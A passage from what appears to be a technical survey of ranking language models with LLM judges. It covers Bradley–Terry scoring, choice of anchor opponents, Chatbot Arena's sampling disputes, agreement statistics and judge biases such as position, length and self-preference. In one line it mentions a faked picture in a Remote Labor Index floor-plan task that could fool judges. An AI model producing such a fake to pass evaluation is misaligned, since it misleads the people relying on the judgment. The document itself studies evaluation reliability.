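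Cycles arise partly because judges favour answers shown in a particular position. But GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles on instructions where the order of the answers did not affect its preferences. Allowing it to declare ties or asking it to reason step by step made cycles more common.

Most of these cycles disappear in the averages. When Xu and colleagues compared 20 models over all the instructions, with each pair shown in both orders, they found no cycle between models. The win rates still didn't fit a single scale. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won 50% against the other, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo actually won 72%, which makes its lead over Claude 3 Opus about 33 Elo points larger than expected.

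### Choosing a common opponent

A star design is the extreme case of imbalance, because it gives every pair of models that doesn't include the common opponent a weight of zero. Ranking by win rate then depends on who that opponent is. In the example, each of the three possible opponents produces a different order, if the opponent's own score is its average win rate against the other two:

| Common opponent | Win rates | Order |
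|---|---|---|
| R | A 60%, B 50%, R 45% | A, B, R |
| A | B 60%, A 50%, R 40% | B, A, R |
| B | B 55%, R 50%, A 40% | B, R, A |

Xu and colleagues found the same dependence in real data. They ranked their 20 models 20 times, using each model once as the common opponent. Only 20% of the models had the same position in every ranking. On average, 61% of the models kept their position between any two rankings. This measure is strict, since two neighbours swapping places counts as two changes. Still, it shows that rankings can change even without cycles between models.

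The largest study of how to choose the common opponent, or "anchor", is *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* by Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026). They had five language model judges compare every pair among 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from demanding user queries and creative writing tasks. This took 866,250 comparisons. They then ranked the models using only the comparisons with one opponent and checked the result against the ranking from all pairs.

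With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best opponent was Gemma 3 27B, a model from the middle of the field. Ranking the models by their results against it put 5 of the 231 pairs in the wrong order. The worst opponent was o3, the strongest model, with 21 pairs in the wrong order. Weak models were also poor opponents. On this evidence, it is a mistake to choose a very strong or very weak opponent, as developers often do because it seems a natural standard.

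One reason is that comparisons are less precise against an opponent that nearly always wins or loses. o3 beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts couldn't separate the other models. But a lack of data may not be the whole explanation. As Don-Yehiya and colleagues used more prompts, the ranking from the average opponent came to agree with Arena's human ranking as well as the all-pairs ranking did, at about 600 prompts. The ranking from o3 still agreed far less. If that gap were purely random error, it should have shrunk with more prompts, although 750 may be too few to rule this out.

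They also conclude that the choice of opponent matters about as much as the choice of judge. When their results are converted to Kendall's distance from the human ranking, switching from the worst judge to the best changed the order of about 9% of model pairs, and doing the same for opponents changed 9–15%, depending on the judge. The comparison slightly favours their conclusion, because the best and worst of 22 opponents tend to be further apart than the best and worst of five judges.

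Their advice depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Someone testing a new method against an existing one should use the existing method as the opponent, without drawing conclusions about other pairs. The professional in GDPval is a similar case, since the main question is how models compare with a human. With up to three models, comparing every pair takes no more comparisons than comparing each model with an outside opponent. For a longer leaderboard, they recommend choosing an opponent from the middle and running a trial on a small sample. In their tests, 10 prompts were enough to identify the worst opponents. The right opponent also changes over time, because a model that ranks in the middle this year will be near the bottom next year.

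### Comparing every pair

Xu and colleagues recommend a round robin, in which every model meets every other, followed by a Bradley–Terry fit. They measured how well this agreed with Chatbot Arena's human ranking of their 20 models, which has 190 pairs. The table converts their correlations into pairs in the opposite order:

| Method | Pairs in opposite order | After correcting for answer length |
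|---|---|---|
| One common opponent | 35 | 17 |
| Round robin | 30 | 13 |

The round robin helps in both columns, but correcting for the judge's preference for long answers helps far more. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found an even smaller benefit from the round robin. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the all-pairs ranking put about 25% of pairs in the opposite order to the human ranking, compared with an average of about 26% for rankings based on a single opponent. The main advantage of comparing all pairs is that evaluators can't accidentally pick a bad opponent, such as o3, for which the figure was 34%.

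In a full round robin, a new model joining a leaderboard of 20 needs 20 sets of comparisons instead of one. Xu and colleagues therefore propose a tournament that uses each result to choose the next opponent, moving towards models of similar strength. The new model then needs only five opponents, and agreement with human rankings was nearly the same as for the full round robin. However, the tournament also compares some pairs more often than others, so if the Bradley–Terry model is false, the new model's score mostly reflects how it does against models of similar strength.

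### Unequal sampling on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena compares some pairs more often than others, which led to a public dispute in 2025. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, some Google and OpenAI models took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons between January and March 2025, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%. These are each company's highest figures for any model on any day, so they exaggerate the usual difference. They also come from a sample of about 5,800 comparisons, an average of roughly 65 a day, so some of the peaks may be due to chance.

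LMArena says in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for visitors. It also disputes a figure of 8.8% for the share of open models, and puts it at 40.9%. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models with only their weights published. Together these make 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's number.

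When the leaders are shown more often, every model's results against them count for more. A model that does well against weak opponents but poorly against strong ones would therefore score lower than if all pairs were compared equally often. The size of the drop depends on how badly the Bradley–Terry model fits Arena's votes, which neither side measured.

One of the critics' proposals is for Arena to use Chiang and colleagues' adaptive sampling rule. This would stop the site from favouring particular companies, but sampling would still be unequal because the rule deliberately gives some pairs more votes than others.

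### Withdrawn models and changing prompts

Arena also stops showing older models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing by spring 2025, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of proprietary models and 88–89% of open ones. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly, and its current policy is to list them all publicly.

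A withdrawn model's old results remain valid as long as visitors keep asking the same kinds of questions, but the questions on Arena have changed. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone rose from 1% to 15.7% between April 2023 and December 2024. A model that is good at Russian but was withdrawn in 2023 has a score based almost entirely on other languages.

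To test the effect, the critics simulated four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind and 20% on the second, and the tasks gradually shifted from the first kind to the second. When they removed D halfway through, the data kept most of its losses to B but lacked the wins it would have had later. The final ranking was completely different from the one with D still present. The critics invented the win rates and made the tasks change much more sharply than they do on Arena, so the simulation shows how the error can arise but not how large it is on the site.

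Withdrawing models can also leave too few links in the comparison graph. If the graph splits into two groups with no comparisons between them, adding 100 points to every score in one group leaves the fit unchanged, so the order across groups is arbitrary. In a second simulation, restricting which of seven models could be compared with each other put four of them in the wrong positions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* doesn't show that Arena's graph has split, and a retired model's old votes still connect it to the other models.

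The mix of prompts keeps changing. Since May 2026, Arena has counted votes from ordinary chats, which involve longer and harder prompts and more coding, according to its changelog. Correcting for biases in those votes doesn't make the prompts the same as the ones older models faced.

### Near-duplicate competitors

A balanced design gives every opponent equal weight, so the ranking can depend on which opponents are included. Suppose we add two models to the balanced example, and judges treat both exactly as they treat R. A now beats each of three opponents 60% of the time and the fourth 40% of the time, for an average of 55%. B's average is 52.5%. A moves from 23 points behind B to 14 points ahead, although neither model has changed and every pair still has 100 comparisons. If the Bradley–Terry model were true, adding the two models would affect only the precision of the estimates.

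Leaderboards have many near-duplicates. On 27 July 2026, Arena added Claude Opus 5 to its text leaderboard twice, at two levels of reasoning effort. It also lists some image models separately by hosting service. Arena sometimes retires a model because the same series has a newer one, which limits near-duplicates but causes the problems with old votes described above.

Near-duplicates also give a developer several chances at a lucky score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private variants from Meta on Arena before the release of Llama 4. If a company tests many equally good variants and publishes only the highest score, that score will be too high. LMArena estimates the effect at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. This is plausible, since 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents give a standard error of 6.3 points, and the highest of 50 such scores should be about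 14 points too high. The effect is larger with fewer votes and shrinks as votes arrive after the release. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the scores of models first tested privately as preliminary until it has enough post-release votes.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is *stratified sampling*, in which evaluators fix the number of comparisons for each pair within each kind of task. The Remote Labor Index did this in part by guaranteeing every pair of agents at least 10 projects. A large leaderboard would need many more votes to do this. A hundred models make 4,950 pairs, so 100 comparisons for each pair in each of 10 languages would take almost 5 million votes. Visitors would also spend much more of their time with weak models. Giving every model the same number of appearances takes fewer votes but leaves few comparisons for each pair. *From Uncertain Judgments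 to Calibrated Rankings* spread about 25,000 comparisons over 55 models, which gives each model roughly 900 appearances but each pair only about 17 comparisons.

Knowing which kinds of task to balance is also hard. Wu, Silwal and Zhang (2026), in *Capturing LLM Capabilities via Evidence-Calibrated Query Clustering*, grouped prompts partly by which models did well on them and fitted separate Bradley–Terry scores to each group. On a measure of how well the scores predicted new comparisons, their groups beat groups based on human labels such as "mathematics" by an average of 17.6 percentage points. A leaderboard could therefore balance its subjects and still have an uneven mix of the skills that separate the models.

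*Reweighting* makes each vote from a rarely compared pair count for more. If the second team counted each of its 10 comparisons between A and B ten times, it would get the balanced result, with B 23 points ahead. But the interval for the gap would widen from about ±89 points to ±150, because most of the evidence would now come from 10 comparisons. If the Bradley–Terry model were true, the team would lose that precision without any benefit.

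Reweighting votes doesn't always remove the bias from comparing some pairs more often than others. If the Bradley–Terry model is true, unequal sampling causes no lasting bias even without reweighting. If it is false, reweighting can at best recover the scores that some chosen balance of pairs would have produced, and only for pairs that have votes. It can't supply a retired model's missing comparisons on this year's prompts. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* therefore goes too far in saying that Arena's reweighting makes its scores unbiased however often the site shows each model.

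The third option is to define scores that don't assume the Bradley–Terry model. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, start from the preference rate for each pair on each kind of prompt and treat a score as a summary of those rates. One summary is a model's average win rate over all the others. Another, the Bradley–Terry projection, finds the scores whose differences come closest to the log-odds of the pairs, with every pair counting equally. A third, rank centrality, is a Markov chain method that scores each model by the share of time an imaginary walker spends on it. All three put B first in the example:

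| Score | B | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 55% | 50% | 45% |
| Bradley–Terry projection, in Elo points around zero | +23.5 | 0 | −23.5 |
| Rank centrality | 34.6% | 33.0% | 32.4% |

If the win rates are accurate, these scores don't depend on whether evaluators compare A and B 10 times or 10,000. But the scores require a good estimate of the win rate for every pair. Frauen and colleagues fill gaps with machine learning predictions, which can include a language model judge's opinions, and use the actual votes to correct errors in those predictions. Their method assumes that every pair has some chance of being compared on every kind of prompt, which is false for pairs that include a retired model. The average win rate is also as sensitive to near-duplicates as the balanced fit, so evaluators who use it still have to decide whether to count three versions of R as three opponents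 or one.

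## How far can the judges be trusted, and does seeing the reference help them?

Comparing every pair equally often doesn't help if the judges pick the wrong output. Evaluators usually check a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people, but the same verdicts can produce very different agreement figures.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two judges compare the same 100 pairs of outputs. They name the same winner in 54 pairs, name opposite winners in 6, and both declare a tie in 10. In the other 30, one names a winner and the other declares a tie. *Raw agreement*, the share of matching verdicts, is 64% if a tie counts like any other verdict, 79% if a tie against a preference counts as half an agreement (GDPval's rule), and 90% if evaluators drop every pair in which either judge declares a tie.

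Some of this agreement would occur by chance. *Cohen's kappa* removes it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement the judges would reach if each kept the same mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. If each judge in the example chose the first output 41 times, the second 34 times and a tie 25 times, the figures are:

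| Treatment of ties | Agreement | Expected by chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verdict like any other | 64% | 34.6% | 0.45 |
| Half an agreement against a preference | 79% | 53.4% | 0.55 |
| Dropped | 90% | 50.5% | 0.80 |

The tie rule affects agreement even after correcting for chance, because dropping ties removes the hardest pairs. Merging categories has a similar effect. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a language model judge and a human annotator sorted statements about places into four categories and agreed on 85.0%, with a κ of 0.685. Merging the categories into "acceptable" and "error" raised agreement to 91.6%, but κ rose only to 0.74, since two judges agree by chance more often when there are fewer labels.

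### Why human agreement is not a ceiling

People disagree even about questions with definite answers. In *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), three people marked each of 1,200 model answers as correct, incorrect or "not sure". Financial professionals had designed most of the questions to be unambiguous, but all three people gave the same definite verdict on only 54% of the answers. Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 14% without a clear consensus, which makes any judge look somewhat better than it would on the full set.

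An automated judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose each person picks the better of two outputs 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two people then agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of comparisons, while a judge that is always right agrees with each of them 80% of the time. The judge's higher agreement rate may simply mean that it makes fewer random mistakes than people do.

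Agreement between people is still a useful comparison. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites the best-known early result, from the 2023 MT-Bench paper, that strong judges agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time on general chat. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were counted and how often people agreed with each other. On a yes-or-no labelling task in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, the judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time (κ = 0.71), and people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (κ = 0.76). The human figure comes from only 90 examples, so its margin of error is about 6.5 points, and the judge could be slightly better than a typical annotator or clearly worse.

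*Judging the Judges* (2024) notes that people often disagree when comparing two outputs, which makes it hard to assess the judges on such comparisons. It avoided this problem by choosing a simple task on which people agreed 98% of the time.

High agreement can also come from shared mistakes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that judges fine-tuned on human evaluations inherit the biases in them. Repeatability is even weaker evidence that a judge can be trusted. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable results that correlated only weakly with a human panel's.

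### Noise blurs a ranking and bias shifts it

Suppose an accurate judge would prefer model A to model B in 60% of comparisons. A noisy judge gives the accurate judge's verdict 70% of the time and otherwise picks between the two at random. A biased judge gives the accurate verdict 80% of the time and otherwise votes for B, regardless of the outputs.

| Judge | A's win rate | A's lead, in Elo points | Agreement with the accurate judge |
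|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 60% | 70 | 100% |
| Noisy | 57% | 49 | 85% |
| Biased | 48% | −14 | 88% |

The noisy judge shrinks A's lead but keeps the order, and more comparisons can offset the noise. The biased judge puts B first. With 10,000 comparisons, its 95% interval for A's win rate is 48% ± 1%, so more data only make the wrong order look more certain. Yet the biased judge agrees with the accurate judge more often than the noisy one does, and its κ is higher (0.76 against 0.69). A judge's agreement rate therefore can't establish that its rankings are right, and evaluators also need to check whether its mistakes favour particular models.

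### Known biases of language model judges

The largest recent measurement covers three biases at once. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, reanalysed 65,208 judgements on four datasets, with 10 to 20 language model judges each. The judgements came from Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*. Liu and colleagues fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model and then added a term for each bias to see how much better it predicted new verdicts. They measured this with log loss, a penalty that is largest for confident wrong predictions. The table shows how much each term reduced it:

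| Data | Order of presentation | Length | Judge's own model family |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-House | 22.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 17.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| MT-Bench | 16.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | 14.0% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

The order of the answers affects the judges' choices the most by far. In the most extreme case, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first answer over 99% of the time when given the same pairs in both orders.

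Length can distort the ranking even though the figures for it are small. Suppose one model always writes longer answers and the judge tends to pick longer answers. A fit without a length term gives that model a higher score, which predicts the judge's votes just as well, so adding the term barely improves the predictions. The bias shows up only when the ranking is compared with an outside standard, such as the human ranking that Xu, Ruis and colleagues used to show how much a length correction helps.

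The same reasoning applies to formatting. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) lists a preference for well-formatted answers among the documented biases, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* adds a preference for answers with citations, even fabricated ones. Liu and colleagues include no term for either, so a model that puts headings and lists in every answer could gain points unnoticed. Showing judges the same text with and without the formatting, in both orders, would isolate the effect of formatting.

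A judge's preference for its own family is harder to measure, because the family's answers may really be better. Liu and colleagues show that if all judges and candidates belong to two families, the votes can't separate bias from a real difference in quality. Suppose each family has one model, which also serves as a judge, and both judges rate the two models' answers as equal. The models may be equally good and the judges fair. But the votes would be the same if one model were better, its own judge were biased against it, and the other judge were biased in favour of its own family. Adding a judge from a third family with no candidate in the ranking can distinguish these cases.

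Krumdick and colleagues avoided this problem by using human verdicts on correctness. Five language models graded answers from six models, including their own, one answer at a time. On average, they accepted wrong answers more often when the answers were their own, especially when they had no reference or used their own answer as the reference. This could happen without favouritism, because a model that makes a mistake when answering may well make the same mistake when grading, and would then accept the same wrong answer from any model.

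### When the judge sees a correct reference

In 2023, MT-Bench gave its judge reference answers written by GPT-4 for the mathematics and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 references and found that 15 had a wrong answer or reached the right one through invalid reasoning.

They corrected these references and added 160 business and finance questions with answers written by professionals. In the pairwise test, the judges saw one correct and one incorrect answer and had to pick the correct one. There were 604 such pairs. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a change of mind counted as a tie. The judges worked with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a human-written one. The table shows their agreement with the human verdicts (κ), depending on whether the judge had been able to answer the question itself:

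| Judge | Solved, no reference | Solved, human reference | Not solved, no reference | Not solved, own answer | Not solved, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

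For four of the five judges, the human reference helped far more on questions they couldn't solve than on questions they could. The fifth, Yi, gained about equally on both because it judged poorly even on questions it could solve. Using the judge's own answer as the reference did not help on unsolved questions and usually made the judgments worse. The small Qwen model with a human reference judged as well as GPT-4o without one on solved questions, and much better on unsolved ones.

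The correctness of a reference mattered more than who wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' overall κ was 0.69 with human-written references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's own verified answers and 0.46 with no reference. It fell to 0.21 with references that people had edited to contain an error. Evaluators can therefore save money by having a model write the references, as long as people check them.

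These gains are probably larger than they would be on a leaderboard, because every pair tested contained exactly one correct answer. In most of the pairs in Remeli and Hardt's study, both answers were correct or both were wrong, and a correct reference alone can't show which of the two is better.

### When the judge and the reference disagree

Lee and colleagues tested how judges grade when the reference contradicts their knowledge. They took four sets of factual questions, replaced the reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade against the new reference. Half of the answers matched that reference, so random grading would score 50%. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type. The judges lost accuracy mostly by rejecting answers that matched the new reference. GPT-5 followed instructions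 much better and lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four sets.

When Lee and colleagues chose a wrong reference that matched the judge's own answer, the drop nearly disappeared. The drop was larger for famous people and for facts that never change. A reference seems to replace a guess more easily than an answer the judge is confident in, which helps explain why Krumdick and colleagues' judges followed the human references on questions they couldn't solve. The risk is that a confident but wrong judge may overrule a correct reference. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step didn't reliably help. On SciQ, it reduced the drop for plausible wrong references from 22.0 to 17.8 points but increased it for random ones from 48.7 to 66.2.

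A judge with no firm belief can make the opposite mistake. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, studied the values that AI agents pass to software, such as the ID of a rental car. In 257 test cases, they placed the correct value in a long list, either within the part the judge could read or beyond it, and always left a wrong value visible. The four judges scored a correct value above a wrong one 92–99.9% of the time when the correct value was visible and 40–49% of the time when it wasn't, compared with 50% for guessing.

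Missing information was only part of the cause. Some correct values are defaults that the software's documentation specifies but the user never mentions. On a benchmark where judges could read the full documentation, they still accepted correct defaults 14–51 percentage points less often than correct values that appeared in the conversation.

This is a reason to expect that a visible reference will make judges penalise valid answers that differ from it. But Ma and colleagues' tasks had one expected value each, and the other two studies also used questions with definite answers, so none of them tested a report or essay that could be good in several ways. A direct test would take two reports that experts consider equally good, one similar to the reference, and measure whether showing the reference changes how often the judge picks the similar one.

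Ma and colleagues also tried a remedy in which a separate model read the agent's full history, without seeing the proposed value, and wrote down what the value should be and where it came from. With this reference, the judges scored the correct value higher 98–99.6% of the time in the test with hidden values. Hiding the proposed value from the model that writes the reference matters. When the researchers instead gave judges passages that contained the proposed value, three of the four judges accepted between 28 and 49 of 59 wrong values. The largest judge accepted only 2.

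### Correcting for order and style

The simplest way to correct for order bias is to show the judge each pair in both orders and average the results. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, each answer wins 90% of its comparisons when shown first and 10% when shown second, so both average 50%.

The average still understates real differences in quality. Let $x$ be the quality gap between two answers, $\gamma$ the judge's sensitivity to it, and $\beta$ the judge's preference for the first position, in log-odds. The better answer's average win rate is

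$$m(x) = \tfrac12\left[\sigma(\gamma x+\beta)+\sigma(\gamma x-\beta)\right].$$

Let $p=\sigma(\beta)$ be the rate at which the judge picks the first of two equal answers. Near $x=0$, the win rate rises with slope $\gamma\,p(1-p)$. Log-odds change four times as fast as a win rate near 50%, so the slope in log-odds is

$$4\gamma\,p(1-p) = \gamma\,(1-D^2), \qquad D = 2p-1.$$

With $p=0.9$, the judge appears to have only 36% of its true sensitivity, and a 100-point Elo gap would look like about 37 points. The models stay in the same order, but the measured gaps are too small, so evaluators need more comparisons to detect them.

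The alternative is to add the bias to the model. Fathullah and Gales (2025), in *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*, add a "home advantage" for one position and estimate it together with the scores, which avoids judging every pair twice. Liu and colleagues go further. If judge $k$ sees model $i$'s answer first and model $j$'s second, the log-odds that it prefers $i$ are

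$$\gamma_k(\theta_i-\theta_j)+\beta^{\text{order}}_k+\beta^{\text{length}}_k L+\beta^{\text{family}}_k F.$$

$L$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' lengths, in standard deviations. $F$ is 1 if only the first answer comes from the judge's own family, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. Evaluators could add a similar term for the difference in the number of headings or lists. They then rank the models by $\theta$ alone, which estimates how the judges would vote if the two answers were equally long and neither had an advantage from order or family.

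On MT-Bench, adding the order term moved GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of claude-v1. A ranking based on 1,689 human votes ranks all six models the same way. But the term lowered log loss by only about 1.5% when predicting those human votes, compared with 16% when predicting the judges' own votes. The term mostly explains how the judges behave and adds much less about which answers people like.

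Leaving out real biases also makes the margins of error misleading. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the 95% intervals from a fit without bias terms contained the true win probability 55% of the time with 1,000 judgements and only 36% with 10,000. The full model's intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

These length corrections may take away credit a model deserves when its longer answer is better because it covers a case that the shorter one misses.

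### Giving each judge a reliability parameter

Judges also differ in how well they notice differences in quality. Xu, Tan and colleagues' judge-aware model gives each judge $k$ its own positive sensitivity $\gamma_k$:

$$P(\text{judge } k \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j) = \sigma\big(\gamma_k(\theta_i-\theta_j)\big).$$

If $\gamma_k=1$ for every judge, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. A judge with $\gamma_k$ near zero chooses almost at random. Doubling every $\gamma_k$ and halving every score would leave the predictions unchanged, so the logarithms of the sensitivities are constrained to sum to zero to fix the scale.

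To see how the model weights judges, let $w_{kij}$ be the number of times judge $k$ preferred $i$ to $j$ in $n_{kij}$ comparisons, and let $p_{kij}$ be the predicted rate. At the best fit,

$$\sum_k \gamma_k \sum_j \left(w_{kij}-n_{kij}\,p_{kij}\right)=0$$

for every model $i$. In the ordinary fit, observed wins equal expected wins. Here each judge's difference between the two counts in proportion to $\gamma_k$, so unreliable judges have little influence. The model estimates the sensitivities from the votes themselves, without any correct answers.

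Xu, Tan and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with a human ranking of 20 Chatbot Arena models. With 10 language model judges, the rank correlation rose from 0.970 with equal weights to 0.996, the value that three swaps between neighbouring models would produce. GPT-4 also moved from third place to first, but its score of 0.728 is practically the same as claude-v1's 0.725, and their intervals overlap almost completely.

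In another test, they combined six weaker judges with two stronger ones, and the rank correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.92. The correlation was measured against the judge-aware model's own ranking from the full data, which favours the method.

In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gain with a similar model that uses each judge's stated probabilities instead of yes-or-no votes. They combined eight small judges to rank summaries of 100 news articles. The average correlation with human scores was 45.2% when they averaged the probabilities, 49.4% with a Bradley–Terry fit and 50.5% with reliability parameters. The best single judge reached 50.4%, so the main benefit of the reliability parameters here was that evaluators didn't have to know in advance which judge was best.

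A low $\gamma_k$ doesn't always mean that a judge can't recognise quality. Liu and colleagues showed that a preference for one position can appear as low sensitivity in the judge-aware model. When they added an order term, the estimated sensitivity of Llama-4-Scout rose from 0.36 to 0.67. On three of the four datasets, the term also changed which three judges had the lowest sensitivities, the ones evaluators might want to drop. The sensitivity of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B was still zero after the correction.

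### Errors that the judges share

Reliability parameters can also reinforce the majority's view. In *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example with a coding expert and two general-purpose judges. Answer A is correct but terse, and answer B is polished but contains a fatal bug. The expert usually prefers A and the other two usually prefer B, so A wins only 31% of the pooled votes. A sensitivity parameter can't fix this, because it changes how strongly a judge follows the common order but not the order itself.

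Yu and colleagues therefore add terms for systematic disagreement between judges. Their model shows that the expert ranks A first, but its overall ranking still puts B first, so evaluators have to decide for themselves to give the expert's opinion more weight.

If all three judges miss the bug, there is no disagreement to find. Suppose every judge treats model B's answers as better than they are by the same amount $\delta$. The log-odds that judge $k$ prefers A are then

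$$\gamma_k\big(\theta_A-(\theta_B+\delta)\big),$$

which is exactly what the model predicts if B's true score is $\theta_B+\delta$. No number of votes can distinguish the two cases. The judges also look reliable, because they are consistent and agree with each other. Qian and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation: without ground truth, a consistent but biased majority looks the same as a majority that is right.

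Bias can distort the ranking even if only some judges share it. Yu and colleagues added a source of votes, about as large as the whole original panel, that systematically favoured one group of models. The rank correlation between their method's rankings before and after the addition ranged from −0.33 to 0.62 across the four datasets. Two simpler methods did worse on three datasets and about equally badly on the fourth.

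Using judges from different model families helps only if the families make different mistakes. On the floor-plan project from the Remote Labor Index, the same faked picture could have fooled any judge that didn't open the 3D file, whichever company built the judge. A verified reference can expose such an error because it adds information the judges lack. For work without a correct answer, evaluators can compare a sample of the verdicts with those of human experts, but this won't reveal biases the experts share with the judges, such as a preference for polished prose.

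## How are the rankings validated, and do they agree with correct answers?

Votes can't reveal a mistake that all the judges share, so evaluators have to check a ranking against something other than the votes that produced it.

### Four kinds of validation

The weakest check is to repeat the evaluation on new data and see whether the models come out in the same order. Suppose one dataset puts two models in the correct order with probability $\pi$. Two independent datasets of the same size then agree about the pair with probability

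$$\pi^2+(1-\pi)^2.$$

With 1,160 direct comparisons in each dataset, the probability that two datasets rank a pair of models in the same order is about 95% for models 20 Elo points apart and 51% for models 2 points apart. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for machine learning on tables that contain text, extends this reasoning to whole rankings. The expected disagreement between two rankings shrinks exponentially as the datasets grow, at a rate that depends only on the hardest pair of models to tell apart.

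Testing a ranking on new data doesn't remove the judge's bias, so it is a stricter test to change the judge as well. But different judges can also agree without being right about accuracy. On *K-Bench* (2026), a set of real scientific requests to AI agents, three language model judges ranked nine models almost identically. Their scores for communication were within a point of each other 91% of the time, but their scores for scientific accuracy were that close only 60% of the time. Their agreement on the ranking may therefore reflect how the answers were presented more than whether they were correct.

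A stronger check is to fit the scores to some of the comparisons and predict the rest, because this tests the distances between models as well as their order. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that Chatbot Arena's scores give the wrong odds for votes between related models, such as two versions or two sizes of the same model. One possible reason is that related models do well and badly on the same prompts. In a separate set of human ratings, the leftover variation had a correlation of 0.50 between two versions of a model and 0.14 between unrelated models. Correcting the odds barely changes Arena's order, since most votes are between unrelated models. Good predictions also don't prove that the preferred answers are better, since a judge that always picked the longer answer would be very easy to predict.

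Evaluators can also compare the ranking with one based on human preferences. This tests whether an automated judge can stand in for people, but any errors in human judgment carry over into the result. The strongest check is to compare the ranking with an independent standard of correctness, such as a withheld answer key.

### Measuring how far two rankings agree

Suppose the accuracy ranking of five models is A, B, C, D, E, and two judges, X and Y, each produce a preference ranking:

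| Model | Rank by accuracy | Rank by judge X | Rank by judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 5 |

*Kendall's correlation* counts pairs of models. If $C$ pairs have the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs have the opposite order,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

Five models make 10 pairs. Judge X reverses two of them (A and B, D and E), and Judge Y also reverses two (A and B, A and C), so each judge has a $\tau$ of (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. *Kendall's distance*, the share of pairs in the opposite order, is $(1-\tau)/2$, or 20% for both.

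*Spearman's correlation* uses the difference $d$ between each model's two ranks. For $m$ models without ties,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)}.$$

The squared differences add up to 4 for judge X and 6 for judge Y, so $\rho$ is 0.8 for X and 0.7 for Y. Squaring makes one large displacement count for more than several small ones. Both $\rho$ and $\tau$ are 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, but Spearman's $\rho$ is usually higher, so a $\rho$ from one paper isn't comparable with a $\tau$ from another.

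Neither Kendall's distance nor Spearman's correlation gives extra weight to first place. Remeli and Hardt point out that Kendall's distance can't distinguish one big error from many small ones. With 10 models, moving the best one to sixth place and swapping five pairs of neighbours both give a distance of 11%. Spearman's correlation is 0.82 in the first case and 0.94 in the second.

A high correlation means less when there are few models. Two random orders of five models agree at least as well as the rankings in the example about 12% of the time. *DR-Arena* (2026), an automated test of AI research agents, reports a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with human votes, but for only six models. Two rankings of six models have that correlation when they differ by one swap of neighbouring models. A correlation that high is very unlikely to be luck, but six models are too few to tell whether the correlation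 for agents in general is closer to 0.6 or 0.95.

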